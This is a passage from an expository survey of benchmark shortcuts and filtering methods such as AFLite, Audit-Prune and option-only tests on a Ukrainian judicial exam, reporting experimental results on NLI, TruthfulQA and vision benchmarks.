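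Le Bras and colleagues also tested whether repeated filtering matters. They used one model to delete the most predictable items in a single pass, leaving as many items as repeated filtering did. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on this easier set and 62.6% on the repeatedly filtered one. Repeated filtering also used 64 classifiers per round instead of one model, so it is unclear how much of the 9.5-point difference comes from repetition.

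Later rounds of filtering may delete relatively few items. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, ran AFLite on the validation sets of SNLI, MNLI and two other benchmarks. The first round usually deleted more than half the items, and later rounds deleted far fewer. The first round deleted more items when a stronger model supplied the embeddings.

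### Whether the filtered data teaches better habits

A harder benchmark isn't necessarily a cleaner one. For better evidence, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a less heavily filtered version of SNLI, with 182,000 items, and tested it on HANS, where relying on word overlap gives wrong answers. The table shows percent accuracy on the non-entailed HANS items, averaged over five training runs.

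| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 550,000 items | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 items | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| AFLite's 182,000 items | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

A model trained on the filtered data scored 25 to 38 points higher than one trained on a random subset of the same size. It also outscored a model trained on the full dataset, which has three times as many items. So the deleted items had led models to rely on word overlap. The model trained on the filtered data still got more than half of the subsequence and constituent items wrong, and its constituent score varied by 15 points between runs. On seven other categories of test items, such as logic, word meaning and typos, it scored within three points of the model trained on the full dataset.

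After further training on ANLI's own data, the model that started from filtered SNLI scored 65.1% on ANLI's first round, against 58.5% for the model that started from all of SNLI. The gains on the second and third rounds were only 0.8 and 2.7 points. This experiment did not include a random subset for comparison.

An artificial dataset gives the clearest test of AFLite, because the experimenters know where the shortcuts are. Le Bras and colleagues arranged two classes of points in concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and added features that revealed the class of 75% of the points. A linear classifier scored between 74% and 84% using those features. After AFLite filtered the data, the same classifier scored between 51% and 53%, close to guessing. A non-linear classifier that could learn the circles dropped only from 84–97% to 71–91%. AFLite had removed most of the planted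 shortcuts and left the real task solvable.

### AFLite deletes whatever is predictable

The shortcuts in SNLI arose unintentionally, and AFLite cannot distinguish them from easy inferences. It uses embeddings of the premise and hypothesis together, taken from a strong model already trained on tens of thousands of SNLI pairs. That model can presumably do much of the task, so a linear classifier on its last layer can too. An item may score high because the word "nobody" in the hypothesis gives away the label or because the inference is simple.

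The deleted examples that Le Bras and colleagues list include both items with familiar SNLI cues and sound items that are easy for other reasons. One contradiction has the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat", which contains two of those cues, a negation and a cat. In another item, the premise says that a man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." The word overlap makes this item easy for a model, but it is a valid entailment. AFLite kept an item in which people throwing tomatoes at each other entails that they are having a food fight, which does take some understanding. It also kept a pair in which an older gentleman speaks at a podium and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral. Many readers would call that an entailment, and a doubtful label can make an item hard to predict.

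### Audit-Prune and its six features

In September 2026, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, published a filter that people can inspect. It works on benchmarks that pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and its classifier sees only six measurements of each answer:

- whether the answer opens with a negation
- the number of negation words
- the share of hedging words such as "probably"
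- the number of words
- the average word length
- the share of different words among all its words

Namjoo and colleagues fit a logistic regression on these six numbers to separate correct from incorrect answers. They measure how well it does this by AUC and keep both answers of a pair in the same fold. They call this step the audit.

Namjoo and colleagues also audited several NLI benchmarks using the hypotheses alone. The AUC was 0.641 for MNLI, 0.591 for SNLI, 0.559 for ANLI and 0.500, equivalent to guessing, for a small RTE set. The audit ranks MNLI as leakier than SNLI, but every hypothesis-only classifier described so far does far better on SNLI. Much of this disagreement comes from the audit's six features, which count negations and words but miss content words such as "outdoors", "sleeping" and "vacation", which are many of SNLI's cues. The number of audited hypotheses is also about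 two thirds of each development set, so the audit probably left out the neutral ones, whose greater length is one of the clearest cues in SNLI.

Namjoo and colleagues cleaned TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Its two-answer version has 790 questions, each with one true and one false answer. The audit separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 68.9%, without using the questions. Most of the signal came from negation. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones. Some of this is legitimate, because the right answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues still argue that true answers in a general test of truthfulness should not be so easy to identify without the questions.

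The pruning part gives each pair a score that measures how much it strengthens the pattern:

*b* = sum over the six features of |weight| × |gap within the pair|, counting only features where the pair's gap points the same way as the average gap in the dataset

Each feature's weight comes from the logistic regression, and the gaps between a pair's answers are measured in standard deviations. Suppose that negation count has a weight of 0.8 and word count a weight of 0.2, and that true answers tend to have more negations and more words. If the true answer in one pair is 2 standard deviations higher in negations and 0.6 lower in words, the pair's score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The word gap is ignored because it runs opposite to the usual tendency. If another pair has equal negations and the true answer is 1 standard deviation longer, its score is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it is removed after the first pair.

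Audit-Prune deletes the highest-scoring pair, refits the regression and recomputes every gap, and repeats this until the audit's AUC falls to a chosen limit. It then goes through the deleted pairs and restores any that keep the AUC within the limit, making further passes until it can restore no more. With a limit of 0.53, this step restored 89 pairs, and the final set had 476 of the 790 pairs and an AUC of 0.528.

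Refitting the classifier after every deletion was essential. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and deleted them in that fixed order, the AUC never fell below 0.583, however many pairs they deleted.

### How clean the cleaned TruthfulQA is

An AUC of 0.528 is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure deletes items until the AUC is low enough. The six features still separate the answers slightly better than chance (p = 0.048). Namjoo and colleagues also ran AFLite on embeddings of the answers, stopping at the same number of pairs, 476. The audit's AUC was 0.603 on the pairs AFLite kept, against 0.715 on random subsets. AFLite did not use the six features, so this shows that a general filter removes part of a specific cue, but less than a filter built for that cue. Comparing the two filtered sets with an embedding classifier would also be informative, but Namjoo and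 colleagues don't report this.

Scores on the 476 pairs left after filtering ranked 14 open models in a similar order to scores on all 790, with a rank correlation of 0.915, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets of 476 pairs averaged 0.961, and 8% of them fell below 0.915, so filtering changed the ranking a little more than removing the same number of pairs at random usually does. The correlation was likely to be high in any case, since the 476 pairs are part of the 790. Some change in the ranking is also desirable if some models had been benefiting from negation, because a cleaned test should move them down.

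In a more telling experiment, similar to the HANS test, Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the internal representations of nine models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which a language model had reversed the usual style, so that the false answer was longer and contained the negations and hedges. With Llama-3.2-3B, the classifier scored 26.7% after training on all of TruthfulQA and 45.0% after training on the cleaned version. With SmolLM2-1.7B, the score rose from 42.7% to 63.4%. The gain was statistically significant for five of the nine models. On 131 new pairs written in a natural style, training on the cleaned data made no significant difference for any model. Llama's 45.0% is still below chance, so cleaning had not removed all the misleading cues from the training pairs.

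Filtering also changed what the benchmark covers. It kept all 11 questions in a category about location, but only 6 of the 22 on superstitions and 1 of the 10 on politics.

Namjoo and colleagues did not clean SNLI or MNLI, and their method would need adapting because it requires exactly two answers per item. In SNLI, one could pair the entailed and contradictory hypotheses for each caption, but this would leave out the neutral ones.

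### The Test-Set Stress-Test

Brown and colleagues cross-fit Qwen2-7B on test questions without the images, a method they call the Test-Set Stress-Test. It handles numerical questions as well as multiple-choice ones, scoring numerical answers by how close they are to the correct value.

Fine-tuning raised scores by about 18 points on VSI-Bench and by 13.1 points on CV-Bench, which is also built from question templates. The gain was 5.4 points on MMStar, which already excluded questions that language models could answer without the image.

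The patterns behind these gains are often crude. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In CV-Bench, 64 of the questions about which of two objects is closer mention books, and books are the answer to 60 of them. Models can learn such patterns without seeing the test set, because training questions made from the same templates share them. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned the video model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions, its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the video and 18.8 points without it.

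Brown and colleagues' pruning algorithm, Iterative Bias Pruning, follows AFLite's loop. It deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, repeats the diagnosis on the rest, and stops when it has deleted a fixed number of questions or when no score exceeds a threshold. They made the published cleaned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, with hand-written filters for each type of question instead of this loop. The filters deleted, for example, questions about objects whose size is close to the average for their kind. In total, they removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions.

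A filter is judged by the gap between a model's scores with and without the video. A filter that removes shortcuts should lower the score without the video more than the score with it. The table shows this gap for the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B. Each filter in the table deletes 54% of the questions.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| Original | 12.4 |
| Random deletion | 12.2 to 12.4 |
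| Iterative Bias Pruning, within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters lowered the score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and the score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap between them from 12.4 to 16.7 points. The automatic loop widened the gap by about half as much. It had to work within each question type, since a milder version that only separated multiple-choice from numerical questions deleted 19.5% of the items and left the gap at 12.4. For five other models, the hand-written filters changed the gap by between −0.5 and +2.2 points. The large changes were in the two models that had scored highest without the video.

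Fine-tuning had taught the model almost nothing on MMMU, so pruning should have had no effect there, and it did no better than random deletion. Pruning 100 questions moved another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points, well within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 produced by 1,000 random deletions of the same size. Without this comparison, the 0.8-point rise could be mistaken for a success, since removing any set of questions changes the scores somewhat.

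### What each filter sees, deletes and guarantees

| | AFLite | Audit-Prune | Test-Set Stress-Test with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the classifier sees | An embedding of the whole item | Six measurements of each answer, without the question | The question and its options, without the image |
| What the filter deletes | Items that classifiers trained on other items reliably get right, for any reason | Pairs that strengthen the six-feature pattern | Questions that a text-only model can answer after training on the others |
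| When it stops | Few items reach the threshold, or the set has shrunk to its minimum size | The audit's AUC is at or below the limit | The deletion budget is used up, or no score exceeds the threshold |
| What the result guarantees | If the threshold ended the run, linear classifiers on that embedding no longer predict any remaining item reliably | The six features barely separate the answers | After a fixed budget, only that the highest-scoring questions are gone |

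Applied to NLI, the Stress-Test would amount to a hypothesis-only classifier with cross-fitting and repeated deletion. It would delete hypotheses that give away their labels, including those that do so through ordinary world knowledge, but it could not remove cues based on word overlap with the premise. AFLite can remove overlap cues and did so in SNLI, but it also deleted sound, simple inferences. Audit-Prune deletes the least by accident, because a person can check each of its six features and decide whether it should predict the answer. However, the audit covers only those features, so a benchmark full of nouns that give away the label could still pass.

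The result of filtering also depends on the classifier. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with embeddings from ESIM, an older and weaker model than RoBERTa, 138,000 training items remained, compared with 92,000 using RoBERTa's embeddings, and RoBERTa scored 78.9% on the filtered data instead of 62.6%. Brown and colleagues found that swapping Qwen2-7B for LLaMA-3-8B changed about 40% of the 1,000 questions with the largest gains, and they conclude that there is no single correct pruned set. They did not repeat the Stress-Test on the pruned benchmark, VSI-Bench-Debiased, so it is unknown how much a text-only model could still learn from its 2,362 questions.

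## Why a filtered benchmark can still be solved by shortcuts

Deleting the items that a cue solves can create a new shortcut. In the earlier example, once the contradictions with "never" are gone, a model can rule out that label whenever it sees the word. Gururangan and colleagues raised this problem in 2018 with the word "no". Suppose a filter deletes all 700 contradictions from 1,000 hypotheses with "no", leaving 150 entailments and 150 neutral items. A model that guesses between the two remaining labels is right half the time, while one that guesses among all three is right a third of the time.

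Before filtering, always answering "contradiction" was right for 70% of these hypotheses, so the best simple rule has become less accurate. But "no" now carries more information about the label, because it rules out one of the three. If the labels are equally common in the whole dataset, "no" supplied an average of 0.40 bits before the deletion and supplies 0.58 bits after it.

The effect on a score depends on what the model learned. A model that follows the old cue predicts "contradiction" for all 300 remaining items and gets every one wrong, so its score makes the benchmark look harder than it is. A model trained on the filtered data can learn the new rule and get half of them right without using the premise. The hard set that Liu and colleagues built from phrases pointing to the wrong label has the same property by design, since a model could beat chance there by avoiding the label the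 phrases suggest.

Filters that retrain after each batch of deletions, such as AFLite, should catch some of these reversals. But AFLite deleted up to 10,000 SNLI items per round, so it could remove every contradiction with a given word before it retrained. It also deletes only items that its classifiers label correctly at least 75% of the time. If a word leaves two labels equally likely, a classifier that relies on it will be right about 50% of the time, so items with that word could survive every later round.

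### A stronger model can solve what the filter kept

The clearest test of whether filtering protects against other models comes from a legal exam. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges published in July 2024 and uses to test candidates for appellate courts. Each question has four options and an official answer. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". A lawyer who knows the civil code could probably pick the right option without reading the question.

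To find such questions, Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the four options, eight times per item, in a random order each time. Random guessing would be right about twice in eight attempts, and five or more times on only 2.7% of items. Ovcharov rejected every item that Haiku got right at least five times, along with nine that had too few readable answers. This left 8,128 items, or 67.8% of the bank. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 of the rejected items, while guessing would be expected to do this on fewer than one.

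The table shows accuracy on the kept and rejected items when models saw the options but not the question. Chance is 0.250. The "habit" column gives the score a model would get from its preference for certain answer positions alone, and the excess is its accuracy minus that score. Ovcharov did not report accuracy on the rejected items for the models marked with a dash.

| Model | Kept items | Habit | Excess | Rejected items |
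|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 | 0.789 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 | 0.730 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.257 | 0.242 | +0.015 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 | 0.337 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 | 0.800 |

Haiku scores below chance on the items it helped to select, so the bank looks clean when tested with Haiku. But GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still find the correct option about half the time. Of the 18 held-out models that Ovcharov tested, the top four in the table score well above their habit scores, and the other 14 score within about 0.03 of theirs.

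The correction for position matters because the correct answer is not equally often at A, B, C and D. The habit score is

habit = sum over the four positions of (share of the model's answers there) × (share of correct answers there)

Llama 3.1 8B answers A for 92% of items, and A is correct for 29% of the kept items, so this formula gives about 0.29. The model's score of 0.292 is therefore almost no evidence of whether it can recognize a correct option, even though the score is higher than DeepSeek R1's.

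Ovcharov also ran a check that doesn't depend on this formula, moving the correct option to each of the four positions in turn on 400 kept items. If a model ignores what the options contain, its accuracy with the answer at a given position is the share of times it picks that position, so the four accuracies must add up to 1. They added up to 2.01 for GPT-5.6 and 1.43 for Sonnet 4.6, but only 1.09 for Amazon's Nova Pro, close to the total for a model that ignores the options' content.

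The answers have been public since 2024, so the strong models might remember them. GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ends before the bank's publication, had an excess of only 0.012, but it is also a weaker model, so the difference could reflect memory, ability or both. Ovcharov therefore hid one wrong option and asked models to reproduce it. Knowledge of the law would not help much, because an examiner made up the wording. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the bank. However, without the question, they were no more likely to pick the right answer on the items they could reproduce than on the others. The confidence intervals are wide (about ±17 points for Gemini), and the test did not include GPT-5.6, which has the largest excess. Memory looks like an unlikely explanation, but these checks don't rule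 it out.

The filter did find a real weakness in the items it rejected, because models other than Haiku could also often answer them without seeing the question. Eleven of the twelve held-out models tested this way scored between 0.518 and 0.789. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which tended to answer A.

Deleting those items helps more against some models than others. Weighted by group size, GPT-5.6's scores on the kept and rejected items imply a score of roughly 0.60 on the entire bank without seeing the questions, compared with 0.515 on the kept items alone. Filtering thus removed only about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. By the same calculation, filtering removed about two thirds of Sonnet 4.6's advantage and nearly all of DeepSeek R1's. These figures are rough because the scores on rejected items come from a sample of 200, but filtering clearly helped least against the strongest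 model.

The same thing happened to a benchmark of questions meant to require scientific software. *ToolGate* (2026) reports that 256 candidate questions passed two screens designed to remove those a model could answer without the software. GPT-5.5 then solved 121 of them (47%) without it. Some of those answers probably came from working the problem out rather than from a shortcut, but the questions still failed to test what their designers intended.

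A stronger filter can also keep items that a weaker one would delete. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes a generator of research questions that uses the model gpt-oss-120b to discard the easy ones. The weaker Llama 4 Maverick, used for the same step, discarded 21.2% of the questions that gpt-oss-120b had kept.

### How far the exam result applies to inference data

An answer option on a legal exam makes a claim about the law that is true or false by itself. Most SNLI hypotheses, such as "The pets are sitting on a couch", cannot be checked against general knowledge, so knowing more helps a model less on SNLI than on a legal exam. The risk that a model answers from its knowledge without using the premise is greater for hypotheses about real people and places, as in ANLI, because a language model may recognize them as true.

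The models also find the answers in different ways. None of Ovcharov's models was trained on the exam, whereas a hypothesis-only classifier learns the writing habits of crowd workers from thousands of labelled items, so its accuracy depends on its training data as well as its general ability. Better classifiers still find more answers, as T5-XXL did on MNLI. Filtering with a logistic regression would therefore probably leave many items that a stronger hypothesis-only classifier could solve.

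Ovcharov's comparison with another exam suggests that item format protects against shortcuts better than filtering does. LEXam has 1,655 four-option questions from Swiss law exams, and the options refer to statements in the question, as in "i und iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228 without seeing the questions, slightly below chance. The closest equivalent in NLI is a dataset that repeats each hypothesis with different premises and different labels.

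### Filters can be unfair to models like themselves

Ovcharov's filter kept the items where Haiku tended to prefer a wrong option. A model with similar preferences will make the same mistakes, so the filter will lower its score too much. Ten of the twelve held-out models chose the same option as Haiku on 42% to 53% of items, compared with 25% if their choices were unrelated. Models that agreed with Haiku more often also tended to have a larger drop in score from the rejected items to the kept ones. But the correlation falls from 0.89 to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence from these twelve models is weak.

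Phang and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 pretrained models, from a tiny version of BERT to large versions of DeBERTa. They fine-tuned each model on the full training data of SNLI, MNLI and two commonsense benchmarks, and used these versions only to measure accuracy. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on a small part of the training data and used its embeddings to run AFLite on the validation items. They then scored all 18 fully trained models on the resulting 18 filtered versions of each benchmark.

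Filtering with a stronger model lowered every model's score. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on the complete MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the version filtered with the strongest DeBERTa. The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next. When the filter and the tested model came from the same pretrained model, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. A researcher could therefore make a competitor's model look worse by using it as the filter.

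Some of the reshuffling may be noise. On the NLI sets filtered by the strongest models, all 18 models scored between roughly 35% and 45%. If 1,000 items were left, a score of 40% would have a margin of error of about three points, but 18 models spread evenly over ten points would be only 0.6 points apart. Such a set could not rank them reliably, even if the filter were fair. But noise would not explain why models fell so consistently on sets filtered by related models.

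Writing items to fool a model seems to cause the same problem. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MNLI and tested them on ANLI, whose second and third rounds contain items that fooled RoBERTa-large. On those rounds, most models scored near chance, but RoBERTa-large scored clearly below it. Because there are so few datasets of this kind, they treat this as a sign rather than a firm result.

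Filtering with several models is an obvious remedy for both a single filter's blind spots and its unfairness to similar models. Ovcharov recommends using models from different vendors, and Phang and colleagues also suggest filtering with several models. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) describes such a filter for benchmarks that combine images with text. A panel of open models answers each question without the image, and the filter removes the question if their average score is at least two thirds. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's quirks on which questions stay, but it also keeps any question that only the best one or two models can answer without the image, and a stronger model is most likely to exploit those questions.

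The opposite rule, deleting an item if any model on the panel solves it blind, removes too many good items. If ten models each guess once on a sound four-option question, the chance that at least one is right by luck is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Ovcharov gives each model eight attempts and requires at least five correct answers, which reduces the risk to 2.7% per model, but the risk across ten models is still about 24%. These figures assume that the models guess independently, so the real loss should be somewhat lower.

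### Hard items include more bad labels

Items that a good model keeps getting wrong are sometimes mislabeled. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa-large on several benchmarks and, after each pass through the data, recorded the probability it gave to each training item's official label. They call the average of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability. Most items, which they call easy to learn, had high confidence and low variability. A smaller group, which they call hard to learn, had low confidence and low variability, meaning that the model gave the official label a low probability throughout training.

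In one hard-to-learn WinoGrande item, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the official answer to who was careless about their work is Amy.

To find more mislabelled items, Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of the WinoGrande labels, retrained the model, and built a small classifier that used only confidence to separate changed labels from original ones. Applied to the unaltered datasets, the classifier marked about 15,000 of some 500,000 SNLI items as probably mislabelled, but only 31 of about 40,000 in WinoGrande, whose builders had checked the labels carefully. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 marked and 50 unmarked items from each dataset without seeing the official labels. In SNLI, 76% of the marked items were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the unmarked ones. In WinoGrande, the figures were 67% and 13%.

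A filter that removes only what a model finds easy leaves mislabelled items in place, so their share grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of SNLI's 550,000 training items, or 16,500, have bad labels. If AFLite kept all of them when it reduced SNLI to 92,000 items, they would make up 18% of the filtered set. This would help explain why human accuracy on SNLI fell by ten points after filtering. Phang and colleagues found the same tendency in the validation items of SNLI and MNLI. The stronger the filter, the less the five labellers agreed on the remaining items, while they agreed on nearly all the items deleted in the first round.

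Wrong labels probably affect filters that read both sentences more than hypothesis-only ones. A good model that reads the premise can predict the correct label even when the official one is wrong, but a classifier without the premise usually can't. In the sample that Vu and colleagues checked, the hard items had fewer wrong contradiction labels than the rest, which is consistent with this. A hypothesis-only filter might therefore leave a smaller share of wrong labels than AFLite, even though it misses more shortcuts.

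Disagreement between people doesn't always mean someone made a mistake, since some sentence pairs have two reasonable readings. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for disputed items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. If three of five people choose neutral and two choose entailment, a model that gives 60% to neutral and 40% to entailment would score better than one that gives 100% to neutral.

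Sorting items by difficulty is another way to avoid losing any. *How Hard is this Test Set?* (Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues, 2024) divides NLI test sets into levels using training dynamics, which are measurements of a model's behaviour during training like those in *Dataset Cartography*. This produces a challenging subset without artificial examples. Researchers can report a score for each level and reread the hardest one for bad labels. That rereading seems essential, because Swayamdipta and colleagues found most of the labelling errors among items that a model fails to learn.

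### Deletion also removes real inferences

Some easy items contain real inferences, such as the step from "dog" to "animal", and Gururangan and colleagues warn that a model trained without these items may never learn such inferences. Removing them from a test set is less serious, but the benchmark then can't show whether a model handles simple entailments. A score of 60% is therefore not evidence that the model fails at inference 40% of the time in ordinary text.

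A model trained without easy items can fail to learn the task at all. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on only the 17% of WinoGrande items with the highest variability, it did no better than guessing. After they replaced a tenth of those items with easy ones, the model learned the task and did better on similar items than a model trained on a random sample of the same size. Replacing too many lowered accuracy again. Deleting every flagged item from a training set therefore looks like a mistake, even if all the flags are correct.

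### Balancing cues across the labels

Gururangan and colleagues thought balancing the artifacts might be better than eliminating them. In the example with "no", this means keeping 150 of the 700 contradictions.

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue that this approach can't eliminate all misleading cues, using a toy example of four movie-review phrases.

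| Text | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can still get a perfect score by memorizing the word pairs without learning what "not" does. Given "not very good", it may recognize "very good" and answer "positive". Preventing this would also require balancing pairs of words, then triples, and so on.

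However, balancing everything leaves a model nothing to learn. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither input alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. If we also balance the pairs, by adding each one again with the opposite label, the inputs no longer predict the label at all. In text, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest document has the same result. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some level of balancing removes all the misleading cues but keeps the useful ones.

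The objection is weaker for hypothesis-only shortcuts in NLI, because we only need to balance each hypothesis across the labels by pairing it with different premises. The pair of sentences still determines the label, as the two inputs do in the example above. A model then can't succeed with the hypothesis alone, though it could still use cues that span both sentences.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also think full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People often have to interpret a sentence with little context, and they do so using default assumptions, for example that someone who receives a gift is happy. A model trained on perfectly balanced data would lack these defaults. This is a good reason not to balance all of a model's training data, but a weaker objection to balancing a test, because a test of whether a model uses a premise should include cases where the default is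 wrong.

The history of filtered benchmarks has been described as an arms race. SWAG, a test of commonsense reasoning, used a model to filter out easy items, and the first systems scored 59% on it. BERT soon reached 86%. Scores rose from 47% to 93% on its successor HellaSwag, which used a stronger filter, and from 79% to 90% on WinoGrande. Rising scores alone don't prove that models found new shortcuts, since better models should also do better on a sound test. But benchmarks filtered to be difficult for one generation of models didn't stay difficult.

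As alternatives to further balancing, Schwartz and Stanovsky propose training data with more negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and models that can decline to answer. They also suggest giving a pretrained model a few examples instead of fine-tuning it on a large dataset, so that it sees fewer artifacts. Researchers now commonly test language models this way, but several open models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested without fine-tuning them on MNLI still seemed to respond to its hypothesis cues.

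### Removing the cue from the text

Instead of filtering out a whole item that contains a revealing phrase, researchers can delete only the phrase. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) did this in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* with decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They trained classifiers to predict whether each of 33,158 claims succeeded, failed or ended in some other way, using a short description of the claim and a summary of the facts. The summaries come from judgments written after the decision, so wording such as "claimant failed to" can reveal the outcome.

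Their best simple classifier used 5,000 three-word phrases. They had the language model DeepSeek mark the phrases that plausibly gave away the result, and it marked 200. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three outcomes, under four conditions.

| Phrases available | F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000, in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 revealing phrases | 56.07 |
| All in training, the 200 removed from the test claims | 60.85 |
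| The 200 removed before training | 61.62 |

The classifier kept most of its performance when given only the 200 revealing phrases, and it did almost as well without them. Law PhD students given the same summaries scored about 51, so the classifier beat them even when it saw only the phrases.

Ovcharov goes too far in concluding, from the contrast between this result and the legal exam, that removing a cue leaves a measurement intact while removing the items doesn't. The two studies ran different tests. Watson and colleagues checked the cleaned text with the same kind of simple classifier they had started with, whereas Ovcharov tried the filtered items on much stronger models. A stronger model might find other revealing phrases in the tribunal summaries. The list of 200 is also uncertain. On a sample of 30 phrases, a law professor and a PhD student agreed on whether a phrase was revealing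 73% of the time, and DeepSeek agreed with the professor only 53% of the time. The high score after removal may therefore come partly from clues that DeepSeek didn't mark. With 1,128 test claims, a one-point difference between two conditions could also easily be due to chance.

In NLI, removing a cue word such as "not" often changes the correct label, so the item would become mislabelled. Removing "sleeping" from "The dog is sleeping" leaves almost no claim to judge. Removing cues suits texts where the revealing phrase is incidental, such as a summary that gives away a court's decision. It could also help with NLI cues like the ungrammatical hypotheses in FN+, where correcting the grammar should not change the meaning.

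### Rewriting the items

Ovcharov tried to repair the exam questions by replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions in the same legal field. Every option would then be real law, and a model would need the question to tell which one was relevant. On 197 items, Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 0.386 to 0.168 without the question, but only from 0.792 to 0.746 with it.

A score well below chance also indicates a cue. Ovcharov had chosen the replacements for their similarity to the question, so they resembled one another and the correct answer stood out. Choosing them for similarity to the correct answer reversed the pattern instead of removing it. Ovcharov considers a score of 0.168 as exploitable as one of 0.386, but that depends on what the exploiter knows. Someone who only avoids Sonnet's choice and picks at random among the other three will be right 28% of the time, barely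 better than guessing, while someone who notices that the correct answer differs from the rest may do much better.

A language model that writes the new options may find it easier to guess the answers without the questions. When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the wrong options for 113 items, it scored 0.381 without the question, compared with 0.274 on the human-written originals. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance, but the risk is easy to avoid by not testing models on options that a related model wrote.

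Writing new items seems to have worked better for inference data, but a simple hypothesis-only classifier still beat chance on the cue-free items of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. Ovcharov's experience suggests running a stronger classifier before calling such a set free of shortcuts.

### Training on biased items and testing against the bias

Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, take nearly the opposite approach to filtering. They argue that subtle biases remain in a filtered training set and are harder to notice and study there. They therefore train the model only on biased items and test it only on items that go against the bias. To do well, the model has to learn something more general than the biased cues.

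The study compared three ways of separating biased training items from those that go against the bias, all using RoBERTa-base. The first treats items on which the model has low confidence during training as going against the bias. The second does the same with a hypothesis-only model. The third groups items with similar embeddings into ten clusters and picks out those whose label is in the minority in their cluster, such as a non-entailed pair among many entailed pairs with high word overlap. Depending on the dataset, 79% to 87% of the training items count as biased.

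The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy in percent on the test items that go against the bias, after training on the full training set and after training on only its biased part.

| How items were separated | MNLI, all training items | MNLI, biased items only | ANLI, all training items | ANLI, biased items only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, both sentences | 59.9 | 51.7 | 14.8 | 5.8 |
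| Low confidence, hypothesis only | 79.7 | 68.2 | 34.9 | 16.0 |
| Minority label in a cluster | 71.9 | 50.5 | 44.3 | 12.3 |

After training on the biased clusters, accuracy on the non-entailed items of HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%. ANLI scores were well below the 33% expected from guessing, so the models were applying cues that pointed to the wrong label. Training on a random subset of the same size made almost no difference, so the losses come from the missing counterexamples. The models still learned the ordinary task, since their accuracy on complete MNLI test items fell only from 90.4% to 88.4%.

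Cue reversal spoils a filtered benchmark, but it is useful here. In the test set, "no" appears with entailment and neutral more often than it should, and a model that has seen only the training set cannot have learned this reversed pattern. The design stops working if the test items, or others selected the same way, get into a model's training data.

When Reif and Schwartz restored 20% of the counterexamples, about half of the lost accuracy came back, but even restoring 70% didn't recover all of it. Two existing remedies barely helped. On MNLI, giving biased examples less weight raised accuracy from 50.5% to 50.7%, and training on only the items with the highest variability raised it to 51.4%, compared with 71.9% for the complete training set. Both methods had looked more promising in earlier work, where the training data still contained plenty of counterexamples.

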